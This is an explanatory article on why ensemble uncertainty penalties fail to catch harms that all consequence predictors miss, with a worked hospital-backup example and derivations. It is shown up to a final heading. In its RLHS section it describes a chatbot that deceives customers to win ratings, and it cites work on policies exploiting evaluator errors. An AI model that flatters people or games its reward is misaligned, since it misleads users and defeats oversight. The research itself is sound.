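# Why uncertainty penalties miss shared blind spots when AI systems predict consequences

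## How are predicted consequences turned into a reward, and what does an uncertainty penalty do?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving each action it tries a number, called the reward, and making high-reward actions more common. The rule or model that chooses the actions is called the policy. When a policy gives advice or carries out tasks on a computer, much of what makes an action good or bad happens later, so some researchers compute the reward from a forecast of the action's consequences. The model that makes this forecast is called a consequence predictor, and it is now usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text.

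Forecasts can be wrong, so a common precaution is to give the same question to several predictors, called an ensemble, and lower an action's score where their answers differ. The spread of their answers is called disagreement, and the amount subtracted from the score is the uncertainty penalty. The penalty works on errors that only some predictors make. If all of them miss a severe outcome, that error produces no disagreement and therefore no penalty.

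### Ratings on the spot and ratings in hindsight

Many AI assistants learn from human feedback. People, or a model standing in for them, compare the assistant's responses, and training favours the kind they prefer. They usually give the rating as soon as the conversation ends. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that such a rating depends on the rater's guess about the future, which the assistant can influence by what it says. For example, a shopping chatbot that promises 8K resolution pleases a customer who wants it, whether or not the television has it, and the customer rates the chatbot before finding out at home.

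Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation delays feedback until after a simulated outcome. A customer, played during training by a language model, talks to the chatbot and picks a product or none. A world model, which predicts how the world responds to an action, then simulates what follows, such as whether the television turns out to have the promised resolution. The evaluator then says which of two such interactions was better, and ordinary preference training uses that judgment. Both on-the-spot and hindsight feedback estimate the customer's expected utility, but the first averages over what the customer believes after the conversation, while the second averages over the world model's forecast. The designer can keep the chatbot's sales talk out of the world model's prompt.

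Liang and colleagues measured true utility by scoring a purchase that lacked the required feature as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. A small chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. In a study with 200 human participants, true utility was 0.43 for the hindsight-trained model and −0.16 for the model trained on immediate ratings, and the regret rates were 23 and 64 per cent. Participants rated the two models almost equally before they learned how their purchases had turned out.

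Most of the benefit remained even with a poor simulator. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model served as the world model. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading anyone about them. This addresses flattery, but not actions whose outcomes the simulator overestimates. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that optimisation can favour those actions. In the shop, the simulator mostly had to judge whether a product met a stated requirement. Liang and colleagues expect that longer chains of cause and effect may need more than a simple query.

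### From an action to a number

A reward built on predicted consequences needs a forecast of what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. In risk analysis, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) answers these three questions with a list of triplets $(s_j, p_j, x_j)$, where $s_j$ is a scenario, $p_j$ is its probability and $x_j$ is the damage it does.

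Take an invented case. An AI agent that looks after a hospital's servers proposes to delete some old backup files. Each predictor receives the proposal and returns its list: storage freed, slower recovery after a crash, and so on, each with a probability and a harm. From its list, predictor $i$ gets a score for action $a$, the expected benefit minus the expected harm:

$$R_i(a) = B_i(a) - \sum_j p_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

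A combining rule then turns the scores $R_1(a), \dots, R_k(a)$ into one reward, and training pushes the policy towards actions with a high reward.

Suppose the freed storage is worth 10 units, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the files hold the only copy of some patients' records, whose loss would be a harm of 1,000 units. The correct score is 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10. Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They want to keep the whole curve of damages. A training pipeline cannot fully follow that advice, because a reward has to be a single number.

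Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, built a system like this for advice with social effects. A language model reads a question and a draft answer and generates events that could follow, then events that could follow those, and so on. Each event has a likelihood and a severity (low, medium or high) and a time horizon. The system ranks the events by likelihood and severity, keeps the top few, identifies the groups of people they would affect, and writes feedback from each group's point of view. A model rewrites the answer using that feedback, and further training teaches it to prefer the rewritten version. On existing safety benchmarks, the method won an average of more than 70 per cent of comparisons with strong alternatives.

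Unlike the scheme above, this system gives feedback as text, with no numerical reward, and has no ensemble to measure disagreement. Its search stops at a fixed depth, or as soon as every event on a level has low likelihood, so it may miss a disaster that could follow only from an unlikely event. Other systems use the same kind of forecast to screen a running agent's actions before they take effect, as in *SafePred* (2026) and the systems that *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines.

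### Rules for combining the scores

The rules for several predictors come mostly from work on reward models, which are models trained to predict how much people would like a response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, whose tests of these rules gave encouraging results, set out three. The simplest is the mean:

$$R_{\text{mean}}(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(a)$$

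Averaging smooths out errors that point in different directions. It is not a cautious rule, since one predictor that badly overrates an action can pull the mean up, and a policy in training will drift towards such actions. The minimum closes that gap:

$$R_{\text{min}}(a) = \min_i R_i(a)$$

Here the reward exceeds an action's true value only if every predictor overrates the action. There is also nothing to tune. However, a single predictor that rates a good action too low can keep the system from choosing it.

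Between the two lies the uncertainty penalty proper:

$$R_{\text{pen}}(a) = R_{\text{mean}}(a) - \lambda\,\sigma(a)$$

where $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Its purpose is to stop the policy from chasing actions that only some of the predictors rate highly. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance, $\sigma^2$, instead. The idea is the same, but a given $\lambda$ then punishes wide disagreement much harder.

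To apply the rules to the hospital example, suppose that the agent could also move the files to cheaper storage, which is worth 5 units and harms nobody. There are five predictors, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Action | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the files | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Delete them; one predictor lists the lost records | 10, 10, 10, 10, −10 | 6 | −10 | −2 |
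| Delete them; no predictor lists the lost records | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If only one of the five predictors foresees the harm, the mean still ranks deleting the files above moving them, while the minimum and the uncertainty penalty both rank moving them higher. If no predictor foresees it, all three rules rank deletion higher by the same margin, even though its true value is still −10.

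A lower confidence bound has the same form as the penalty but makes a stronger claim:

$$L(a) = \hat R(a) - \beta\,\sigma(a), \qquad \Pr\big[\,r^*(a) < L(a)\,\big] \le \delta$$

Here $\hat R(a)$ is the estimate, often the ensemble mean, $r^*(a)$ is the true value, and $\sigma(a)$ now stands for the typical size of the estimate's error. The designer picks $\beta$ so that the true value lies below the bound with probability at most $\delta$. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero and $\sigma$ is correct, a $\beta$ of about 1.64 gives a $\delta$ of 5 per cent. The bound protects against choosing an action that looks best only because its estimate is noisy.

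Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) observed this noise in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. They also simulated a choice among three options in which the worst option had the noisiest estimate. A policy that ignored the noise had a 39 per cent chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15 per cent for a policy that took it into account. In that simulation the estimates scatter around the true values, so any overestimate comes from chance, not a built-in bias.

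The last rule works on a different spread. Conditional value-at-risk is the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, and *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it in place of the ordinary average as the goal of training:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)\,\big]$$

where $q_\alpha(R)$ is the value that marks off the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. It guards against an action that is good on average and occasionally ruinous. For the predictor that listed the lost records, deletion has an expected score of −10, but the worst 2 per cent of outcomes average −990. For the other four predictors the figure is 10 on either measure, because their lists have no bad tail to average. How small to make $\alpha$ is an open practical question. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model whose $\alpha$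 a user can change after training, and leaves the choice of its value as an unsolved calibration problem.

### Randomness and ignorance

Conditional value-at-risk and the disagreement penalty respond to two different kinds of uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), uses the standard names for them, aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the events themselves, such as whether a sound pump fails tonight. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, such as having scarce data or not knowing whether the model describes the plant correctly. Tossing a coin that everyone knows to be fair involves only aleatory uncertainty, but tossing a bent coin for the first time involves both kinds, because nobody knows its odds.

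For an ensemble there is a textbook way to separate them. If $Y$ is the outcome and $i$ a predictor drawn at random from the ensemble, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid i)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid i]\big)$$

The first term is the randomness that each predictor reports, averaged over predictors. The second is their disagreement, or how far their central forecasts differ. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that researchers often treat the first as an estimate of randomness and the second as an estimate of ignorance. A penalty on disagreement is therefore meant to keep the policy away from actions whose effects the predictors have not learned.

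Models sometimes disagree more about actions missing from their training data. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble on records of a two-lever game in which nobody had pulled the second lever. The models agreed closely about the first lever, and their spread on the second was about ten times as wide. Ni and colleagues use the example to argue that penalties can make a policy miss better rewards. With a large enough $\lambda$, the policy always pulls the familiar lever, even when the unknown one gives a higher reward. A policy trained on the average over the models instead tries the unknown lever briefly, then settles on the better of the two. Trying the unknown lever does no lasting damage in this game, whereas deleting patient records can.

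A more serious objection is that disagreement between models can be small where uncertainty is large. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses ensembles of neural networks and finds that their spread is smaller than the true epistemic uncertainty where training determines what the networks predict. Elsewhere, the spread reflects the random numbers the networks started from, and its size depends on a training setting. *JUCAL* reports that if every member of an ensemble is too simple for the problem, such as straight lines fitted to a curve, typical ensembles count the resulting error as randomness. The paper adds that this problem disappears once the models are flexible enough.

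Both terms of the decomposition also come from the predictions alone. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensemble forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle, treats this as a practical advantage because forecasters can compute similar measures before they know the outcome. It also means that the penalty uses no information about the actual outcome.

### Shared blind spots

A shared blind spot is a severe outcome that has a real chance of happening but that every predictor rates as almost impossible or almost harmless. It can occur in any of the three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet.

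The predictors may all leave out a scenario. If none of them lists the possibility that the backups are the only copy, deletion scores 10. They may instead list the scenario but give it far too small a probability. If every predictor puts the chance of losing the records at one in a million, when the real figure is one in fifty, deletion scores 9.999. They may also get the scenario and its probability right but underestimate the harm. If every predictor gives a 2 per cent chance that some archived files become unrecoverable, but counts this as 1 unit of harm because the files are old, deletion scores 9.98. The true value is −10 in all three cases. Because the predictors agree in each case, taking the lowest score or subtracting any multiple of their disagreement does not change the result. Averaging the worst few per cent of outcomes helps only if the predictors list a bad outcome and rate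 it both likely enough and harmful enough to affect that average.

In a handbook for nuclear regulation, Drouin and colleagues call what a risk model leaves out "completeness uncertainty", and they separate omissions the analysts know about from those they don't. Analysts can put a cautious upper limit on a known omission, but for unknown ones the handbook uses other methods, such as safety margins. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category to every list of scenarios, with a probability estimated from how long the world has gone without such a scenario. That estimate needs a record of experience, which exists for a reactor fleet but may not exist for a newly proposed action. The extra category also doesn't settle how bad the unnamed scenario would be.

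The three cases look alike in the reward but differ in the predictors' lists. A reviewer who reads the lists can find and dispute the one-in-a-million figure or the single unit of harm, but has no entry to dispute if no predictor thought of the lost records.

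## Why does agreement among predictors not measure the error they share?

In the hospital example, the five predictors that all left out the lost records were each wrong by 20 units, yet they agreed exactly. Disagreement measures how far the predictors' answers are from one another, not how far they are from the truth. Some short algebra shows how much disagreement can reveal about error and what it misses.

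### What disagreement proves

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied neural networks that learn the same task separately and then pool their answers. Let $R_i$ be the score that predictor $i$ gives an action, $\bar R$ the mean of the $k$ scores and $r^*$ the true value. Then

$$(\bar R - r^*)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - r^*)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar R)^2$$

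The squared error of the predictors' average equals their average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby call this variance the ambiguity, which gives the identity its name, the "ambiguity decomposition".

To prove this, we write each predictor's error as its difference from the mean plus the mean's difference from the truth. When we square that sum and average it over the predictors, the cross term vanishes because the differences from the mean add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the disagreement plus the squared error of the mean. The proof makes no assumption about where the errors come from.

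If one of the five predictors in the hospital example lists the lost records, the scores are 10, 10, 10, 10 and −10. Their average squared error is 320 and their variance is 64, so the squared error of the mean is 256. If no predictor lists the lost records, the average squared error is 400 and the variance is zero, so averaging removes none of the error.

The left side of the identity cannot be negative, so the average squared error is at least as large as the disagreement. Wide disagreement therefore means that the predictors are, on average, far from the truth, but when disagreement is narrow, the average error can still be any size above it. Krogh and Vedelsby point this out, and add that strongly biased networks compute similar functions and so agree even on inputs outside their training data.

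In one experiment, five networks used their disagreement to choose training examples. They learned a simple curve one example at a time, each time adding the example on which they disagreed most out of 800 random candidates. They learned the curve better this way than from random examples. If all five share a mistake, they agree, and a useful example goes unlabelled for a while. An uncertainty penalty allows an action when disagreement is low, so a shared mistake there can lead to a harmful action.

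The identity also seems to count against penalizing disagreement, because for a given average error, the more the predictors disagree, the closer their mean is to the truth. A penalty makes sense only if actions with wide disagreement also tend to have much larger average errors, which is true for one kind of error.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse panels of models that score answers. In their simplest case, each score is the true value plus a shared error $c$, the same for every predictor, and an individual error $u_i$:

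$$R_i = r^* + c + u_i$$

Suppose that these errors average zero over the possible actions, that they are independent of one another, and that all the $u_i$ have the same variance. The error of the mean score is $c$ plus the average of the individual errors, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar R - r^*) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}$$

For the disagreement, subtract the mean score from a single score. Both contain $r^*$ and $c$, so these cancel and leave $R_i - \bar R = u_i - \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average individual error. The expected disagreement is therefore

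$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar R)^2\Big] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement among predictors does not include the error they share, because that error cancels when their predictions are compared. Disagreement is therefore a fair warning when individual errors grow, since it rises along with the total error, but it stays the same when the shared error grows and raises the total.

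Two hypothetical ensembles, each with five predictors, show how misleading agreement can be. In both, each predictor's error has a variance of 10.

| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only individual error | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Mostly shared error | 9 | 1 | 9.2 | 0.8 |

The predictors in the second ensemble disagree a tenth as much as those in the first, but the variance of their mean's error is more than four times as large. Adding predictors widens the gap. With 100 in each ensemble, the variance of the mean's error falls to 0.1 in the first but only to 9.01 in the second.

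In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much of their error language models share. Six models answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the proportion choosing each answer with real survey results. He­re, 58 per cent of the variance in error was common to all six models. About two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so Zerhoudi estimated it from the real answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error in those five fell by a third, from 0.194 to 0.129. The disagreement between models did not change, because every model's prediction moved by the same amount. The models, which include GPT-4o, are far behind today's best, so the percentages may differ for newer models, but an error shared by any set of models cancels out when their predictions are compared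 with each other.

In the same study, disagreement was a better sign of error in predicted differences between two countries, where a shared error that is equal in both cancels out. A predicted difference that was off by more than ten percentage points had more disagreement than a sound one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for single-country predictions and 50 per cent by chance. Choosing between two actions is also a comparison, so a shared error that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the choice. But when predictors all overlook a possible disaster, the error seldom raises both scores equally. For example, losing the records is a possible result of deleting the files but not of moving them, so overlooking it raises only the score for deleting, and the error stays in the difference between the two scores.

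Even for differences between countries, low disagreement was only weak evidence that the predictions were right. After Zerhoudi removed the fifth of the comparisons with the most disagreement, 54.8 per cent of the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict were still wrong, down from 63.7 per cent. In a separate analysis of the full distribution of answers to a question, the predictors shared 94 per cent of the error variance, and disagreement identified bad predictions no better than chance.

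Economists who study forecasts use the same split. *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) shows that the total uncertainty of economic forecasts equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect in future shocks that affect everyone. How well disagreement approximates uncertainty therefore depends on how stable the economy is and how far ahead the forecasters look. The added term includes only the variability that forecasters expect, so it helps account for recessions and oil shocks but leaves out any kind of shock that none of them has considered.

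### Why no calculation on the scores can recover the shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can work out the shared error from the predictors' scores alone, a result they call the identification limit. Replacing the variance with a more sophisticated statistic of those scores will therefore not help.

Each score is the sum of a true value and an error. Choose any quantity $h$, which may differ from action to action. Add it to each action's true value and subtract it from every predictor's error:

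$$R_i = r^* + e_i = (r^* + h) + (e_i - h)$$

No score has changed, but the shared error has changed by $h$. Any calculation that uses only the scores therefore gives the same result in both cases. The formal version requires $h$ to average zero over the candidate actions. This excludes errors that are the same for every action, which would not affect the choice.

Two hospitals' servers can look the same in the description that the predictors receive. In the first hospital, every old backup has a second copy, so deletion is worth 10 and the predictors are right. In the second, there is a 2 per cent chance that the files are the only copy of some records, so deletion is worth −10 and every predictor is wrong by 20. All five predictors predict 10 in both hospitals, so any function of their predictions, such as the standard deviation or the minimum, is also the same in both.

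The proof limits what someone can infer from the scores, but does not imply that the predictors must be wrong. A predictor that could inspect the second hospital's files might well give a different score there. Afrin and Shihab leave two ways around the limit. Someone can use an external anchor, such as an observed outcome, or make an extra assumption about the errors, such as that the predictors err independently. Independence would make the shared error zero, but no one can tell from the scores whether that assumption is true.

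### Bias that looks like noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that standard methods for measuring a model's ignorance have the same gap. Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error into three parts: randomness in the outcome, squared bias and variance. If the same kind of model were trained many times on fresh data, bias would be the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance would be the scatter of the predictions around their average. The standard methods measure variance and leave out bias.

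Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data contain almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. They fit it with a deep ensemble, a set of copies of one network trained on the same data from different random starting values. On the left, the copies miss the true curve in much the same way, so the estimate of ignorance stays low. The estimate of randomness is high there, even though the data contain almost none.

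The false randomness comes from how the networks learn. Each one predicts a value and also how widely the data scatter around it. If the true curve is $f$, the network's prediction is $\hat f$ and the real noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then the variance that the network learns is, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \sigma^2 + (f - \hat f)^2$$

The network's own squared error becomes part of the noise estimate. A penalty on disagreement then ignores it.

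With 100 training examples, the ensemble's estimate of ignorance averaged 0.007. The average bias was 0.147, or about 0.022 when squared for comparison with a variance. With 500 examples, the estimate fell to 0.004 and the squared bias to 0.010, still more than twice the estimate. Jiménez and colleagues found the same pattern with other methods and in a real dataset.

Making the models more flexible removes only part of the bias, although *JUCAL* says this problem disappears once they are flexible enough. A flexible network could in principle represent the curve, but it learns from limited data, and training usually includes regularisation, which discourages it from fitting every wiggle in the data. Regularisation reduces the scatter between networks but increases bias, so it can make an ensemble agree more while adding to the error its members share.

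The deep ensemble also missed much of the variance. Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 fresh datasets of 100 examples, with ten random starts for each, and found a variance of 0.041, about six times the deep ensemble's figure. All members of a deep ensemble learn from the same dataset, so they share any error caused by its chance features. For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues advise treating such estimates as lower bounds on ignorance and checking bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

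Members of an ensemble can also share an assumption. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) describes a car approaching a fork in the road. A model that can only predict a single bell curve averages the two lanes and steers between them. Retraining it from new starting values would not reveal the danger, because every copy would be built on the same assumption. Consequence predictors could have this problem too, for instance if the designer gives them all a form that covers only effects in the first month.

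### When a penalty reverses the right choice

The penalty can fail to help, and it can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one, because it lowers the scores of actions whose risks the predictors have detected but disagree about.

In an invented example, five predictors estimate the losses from two plans, and each plan's score is its benefit minus its expected loss. Plan A has a benefit of 14, and the predictors expect losses of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, so its mean score is 10 with a standard deviation of 2.28. The mean is correct, so plan A is worth 10. Plan B has a benefit of 10, and all five predictors give it a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units, an expected loss of 1. Its mean score is 9 with a standard deviation of 0. But the true chance of that loss is 2 per cent, so the expected loss is 20 and plan B is worth −10.

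| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 9 | A |
| Mean minus 2 standard deviations | 5.44 | 9 | B |
| Minimum | 7 | 9 | B |
| True value | 10 | −10 | A |

Choosing by the mean gives plan A. Penalizing the standard deviation switches the choice to plan B when $10 - 2.28\lambda$ falls below 9, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 0.44. If the penalty uses the variance instead, as in Coste and colleagues' work, $\lambda$ only has to exceed about 0.19. Choosing by the minimum also gives plan B. In each case, the cautious rule's choice turns out 20 units worse than the mean's.

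The result depends on the plans' mean scores. If plan B's mean were much lower, a moderate penalty would not change the choice, and if it were already higher, the penalty would only widen plan B's lead. But the pattern can arise in ordinary cases, where one action has risks that people discuss and estimate differently and the other has a risk that every predictor underrates in the same way. A policy that searches through many actions has more chances to find one like plan B.

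One dissenting predictor would prevent the mistake, as in the hospital case. If one of the five predictors gave the disaster its true 2 per cent chance, both cautious rules would score plan B at −10.

Conditional value-at-risk would also help here, because the predictors at least include the disaster among the possible outcomes. By their own figures, the worst 2 per cent of plan B's outcomes average −40. If they treat plan A's losses as certain, plan A still scores 10 on that measure, so it ranks above plan B.

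### No disasters in N simulated runs

Instead of asking a predictor for a probability, a designer can have it act out the future many times and count the disasters. If there are none, statistics gives an upper limit on how common they can be. Let $p$ be the chance of a disaster in one run. The chance of none in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ for which this is still at least 5 per cent satisfies

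$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended the statistician Hanley's "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial shows no cases of a side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

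The surgeons' results put an upper bound on the real risk for similar patients because their patients were real, whereas simulated runs put a bound only on the risk in the simulator. Suppose that a predictor simulates plan B 1,000 times, and that disasters occur in its simulations at a rate of 0.1 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance that no run contains a disaster. If none does, the upper bound is 0.3 per cent. That is correct for the simulator, but the real rate is 2 per cent, nearly seven times as high.

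If the simulator cannot produce the disaster at all, a million runs will contain none and the bound will be 3 in a million, even though the real rate is 2 per cent. Extra runs tighten the bound on the simulator's rate, not the real rate, and so does pooling runs from five simulators with the same omission.

In Zerhoudi's survey data, sampling noise made up at most 9 per cent of each model's squared error for average answers and differences between them. The rest was bias, which repeated sampling would not reduce. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 31B's answers varied by 0.014 around a value that was off by 0.68, on scales about four units long.

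### Can disagreement flag an unfamiliar action?

Defenders of the penalty can reply that it works even when no predictor foresees the harm. Training makes predictors agree where they have data. On an action unlike anything in their training, they may extrapolate differently, and their scores will then spread out. The penalty steers the policy away from the action because it is unfamiliar, and so avoids harms from it that nobody has thought of.

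In the lever game of Ni and colleagues, the models disagreed far more about the lever that nobody had pulled. Deep ensembles are widely used to detect unfamiliar data, although *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) describes their behaviour on such data as poorly understood. Disagreement is also associated with error in language models. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) compares several reasoning paths from the same model. Across five models and three benchmarks, answers with low agreement were typically wrong 40 to 70 per cent of the time, while unanimous answers were generally wrong less than 15 per cent of the time. Agreement is therefore useful for sorting answers, but some unanimous answers are still wrong.

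The defence works only if the action looks unfamiliar to the predictors. Deleting old backups is a routine task, and a language model's training data probably describes it many times. The danger comes from a fact about this hospital that the proposal does not mention, so the input may contain nothing to make the predictors disagree.

Predictors can agree even on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on increasingly unusual images and text from eight datasets. The predictions tended to drift towards one constant answer, close to the best guess possible without the input. The researchers found that unusual inputs produce smaller values in the later layers, so the output depends mostly on constants learned in training. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool a network.

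There is reason to expect ensemble members that learn from the same data with the same objective to drift to the same constant, though Kang and colleagues did not test this. For a network that minimises squared error, the best constant is the average outcome in the training examples. If most of those outcomes are harmless, every predictor would fall back on forecasting little harm when the action is new.

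Omissions are especially likely to coincide, because predictors can describe a disaster in many ways, but all those that leave it out make the same forecast, that it will not happen. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), which studies a model's answers to reworded versions of a question, proves that high agreement on a wrong answer requires the errors to concentrate on one alternative. If the wrong answers were always split evenly between two alternatives, any answer with more than half the votes would have to be right. In the cases where the most common answer was wrong, the errors were more concentrated than that, and agreement typically had to exceed about 67 to 75 per cent to rule out a wrong answer. If all the errors fall on one answer, no level of agreement can rule it out. Nobody can calculate the threshold when the model is in use, because that requires knowing the right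 answer.

Different models can make the same error for the same reason. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six were not genuine shared errors. The other four came from a convention or assumption that all the models shared. In one, every model gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

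Even when novelty makes predictors disagree, the disagreement may be too small for the penalty to change the choice. Deletion has a mean score of 10 if no predictor includes the lost records, and moving the files scores 5. With $\lambda$ at 1, the penalty changes the choice only if the standard deviation is more than 5 units. Predictors that omit the records may differ only about how much storage the deletion will free, and a spread of 1 or 2 units would leave deletion ahead. A larger $\lambda$ would stop the deletion, but it would also rule out many safe actions on which the predictors differ. Consulting a person when predictors disagree widely avoids the need to convert unfamiliarity into units of harm.

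The drift towards a constant can provide some protection. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Declining is the best choice for a network that ignores the input, so the networks tended to decline on unfamiliar inputs. A consequence predictor with a similarly cautious default could lower the score of a strange action even when the whole ensemble agrees. However, something in the input would still have to mark the action as strange, and the request to delete old backups may contain no such sign.

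## What do the guarantees for pessimistic decisions assume?

Several papers prove that a cautious decision rule is safe, or close to the best rule available. These proofs don't contradict the fact that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, because each also assumes a condition about the truth, which a shared blind spot can break. Proofs about learning from fixed records assume that the penalty is at least as large as the real error, and the Bayesian proofs assume that one of the hypotheses describes the world correctly.

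### A penalty that covers the real error

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records, such as past treatments and their results, without letting it try anything new. One danger is that an action looks best only because its estimate is noisy, as in the simulation by Banerjee and colleagues. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) point out in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that this can happen to an action that appears only once in the records.

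To prevent this, Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty $\Gamma(a)$ from each estimate and choose the action with the highest result. For a single decision, the penalized value is

$$L(a) = \hat R(a) - \Gamma(a)$$

and the penalty has to satisfy

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat R(a) - r^*(a)| \le \Gamma(a)\ \text{for every } a\,\big] \ge 1 - \xi$$

where $\xi$ is a small chance of failure. In words, the penalty must be at least as large as the true error for all actions at once, with high probability. In problems with many steps, the learner makes the same subtraction at each step, and $\hat R$ also includes the estimated value of everything that follows.

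The guarantee then takes one line to prove. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest penalized value and $a^*$ the action that is really best:

$$r^*(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat R(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat R(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; r^*(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The outer two inequalities hold because the penalty is at least as large as the error, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest penalized value. The value of the learner's choice therefore falls short of the best action's value by at most twice the penalty on the best action. Penalties on bad actions do not appear in this bound, so they can be very large without weakening it.

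In the hospital example, all five predictors score deletion at 10, but its true value is −10. A valid penalty would have to be at least 20, which would lower deletion's score to −10 or less and make moving the files, at 5, the better choice. The predictors' disagreement is 0, so a penalty that is a multiple of it is also 0. The first inequality then fails, because it would require −10 to be at least 10.

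### Where a valid penalty can come from

Jin and colleagues do construct a penalty that meets the condition, for what they call a linear problem. The designer knows a list of features for each situation and action, and the expected rewards and the chances of what happens next are linear functions of those features. In the simplest case, where every action has a feature of its own, their formula reduces to

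$$\Gamma(a) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(a)+1}}$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of times the action appears in the records, and $\beta$ grows with the number of features, the number of steps and the confidence required. The penalty depends on how much evidence there is about an action, not on how much the models' predictions differ. An action that nobody has tried gets the full $\beta$, even if every model predicts the same outcome for it.

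The proof still assumes that the records come from the same process in which the policy will act, and that the features capture whatever affects the outcome. If servers in two hospitals have the same description, they have the same features, so no function of those features can give the right value for deletion in both. If the records come from hospitals where every backup has a second copy, $N(a)$ may be large and the penalty tiny, while the error in a hospital without second copies is still 20.

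The condition on features is called realizability, which means that the learner must be able to represent the true function. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) reports that existing guarantees for offline learning assume realizability holds exactly, and that what happens when it fails is poorly understood. Steier warns that applying the linear results to features from an arbitrary deep network can create misleading confidence, and proposes fitting the value estimates on one set of data and checking whether their errors on held-out data grow with the number of steps. Because this check uses recorded outcomes, it can expose an error that all the models share, if the error shows up in the held-out data.

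### Why ensemble spread is only a substitute

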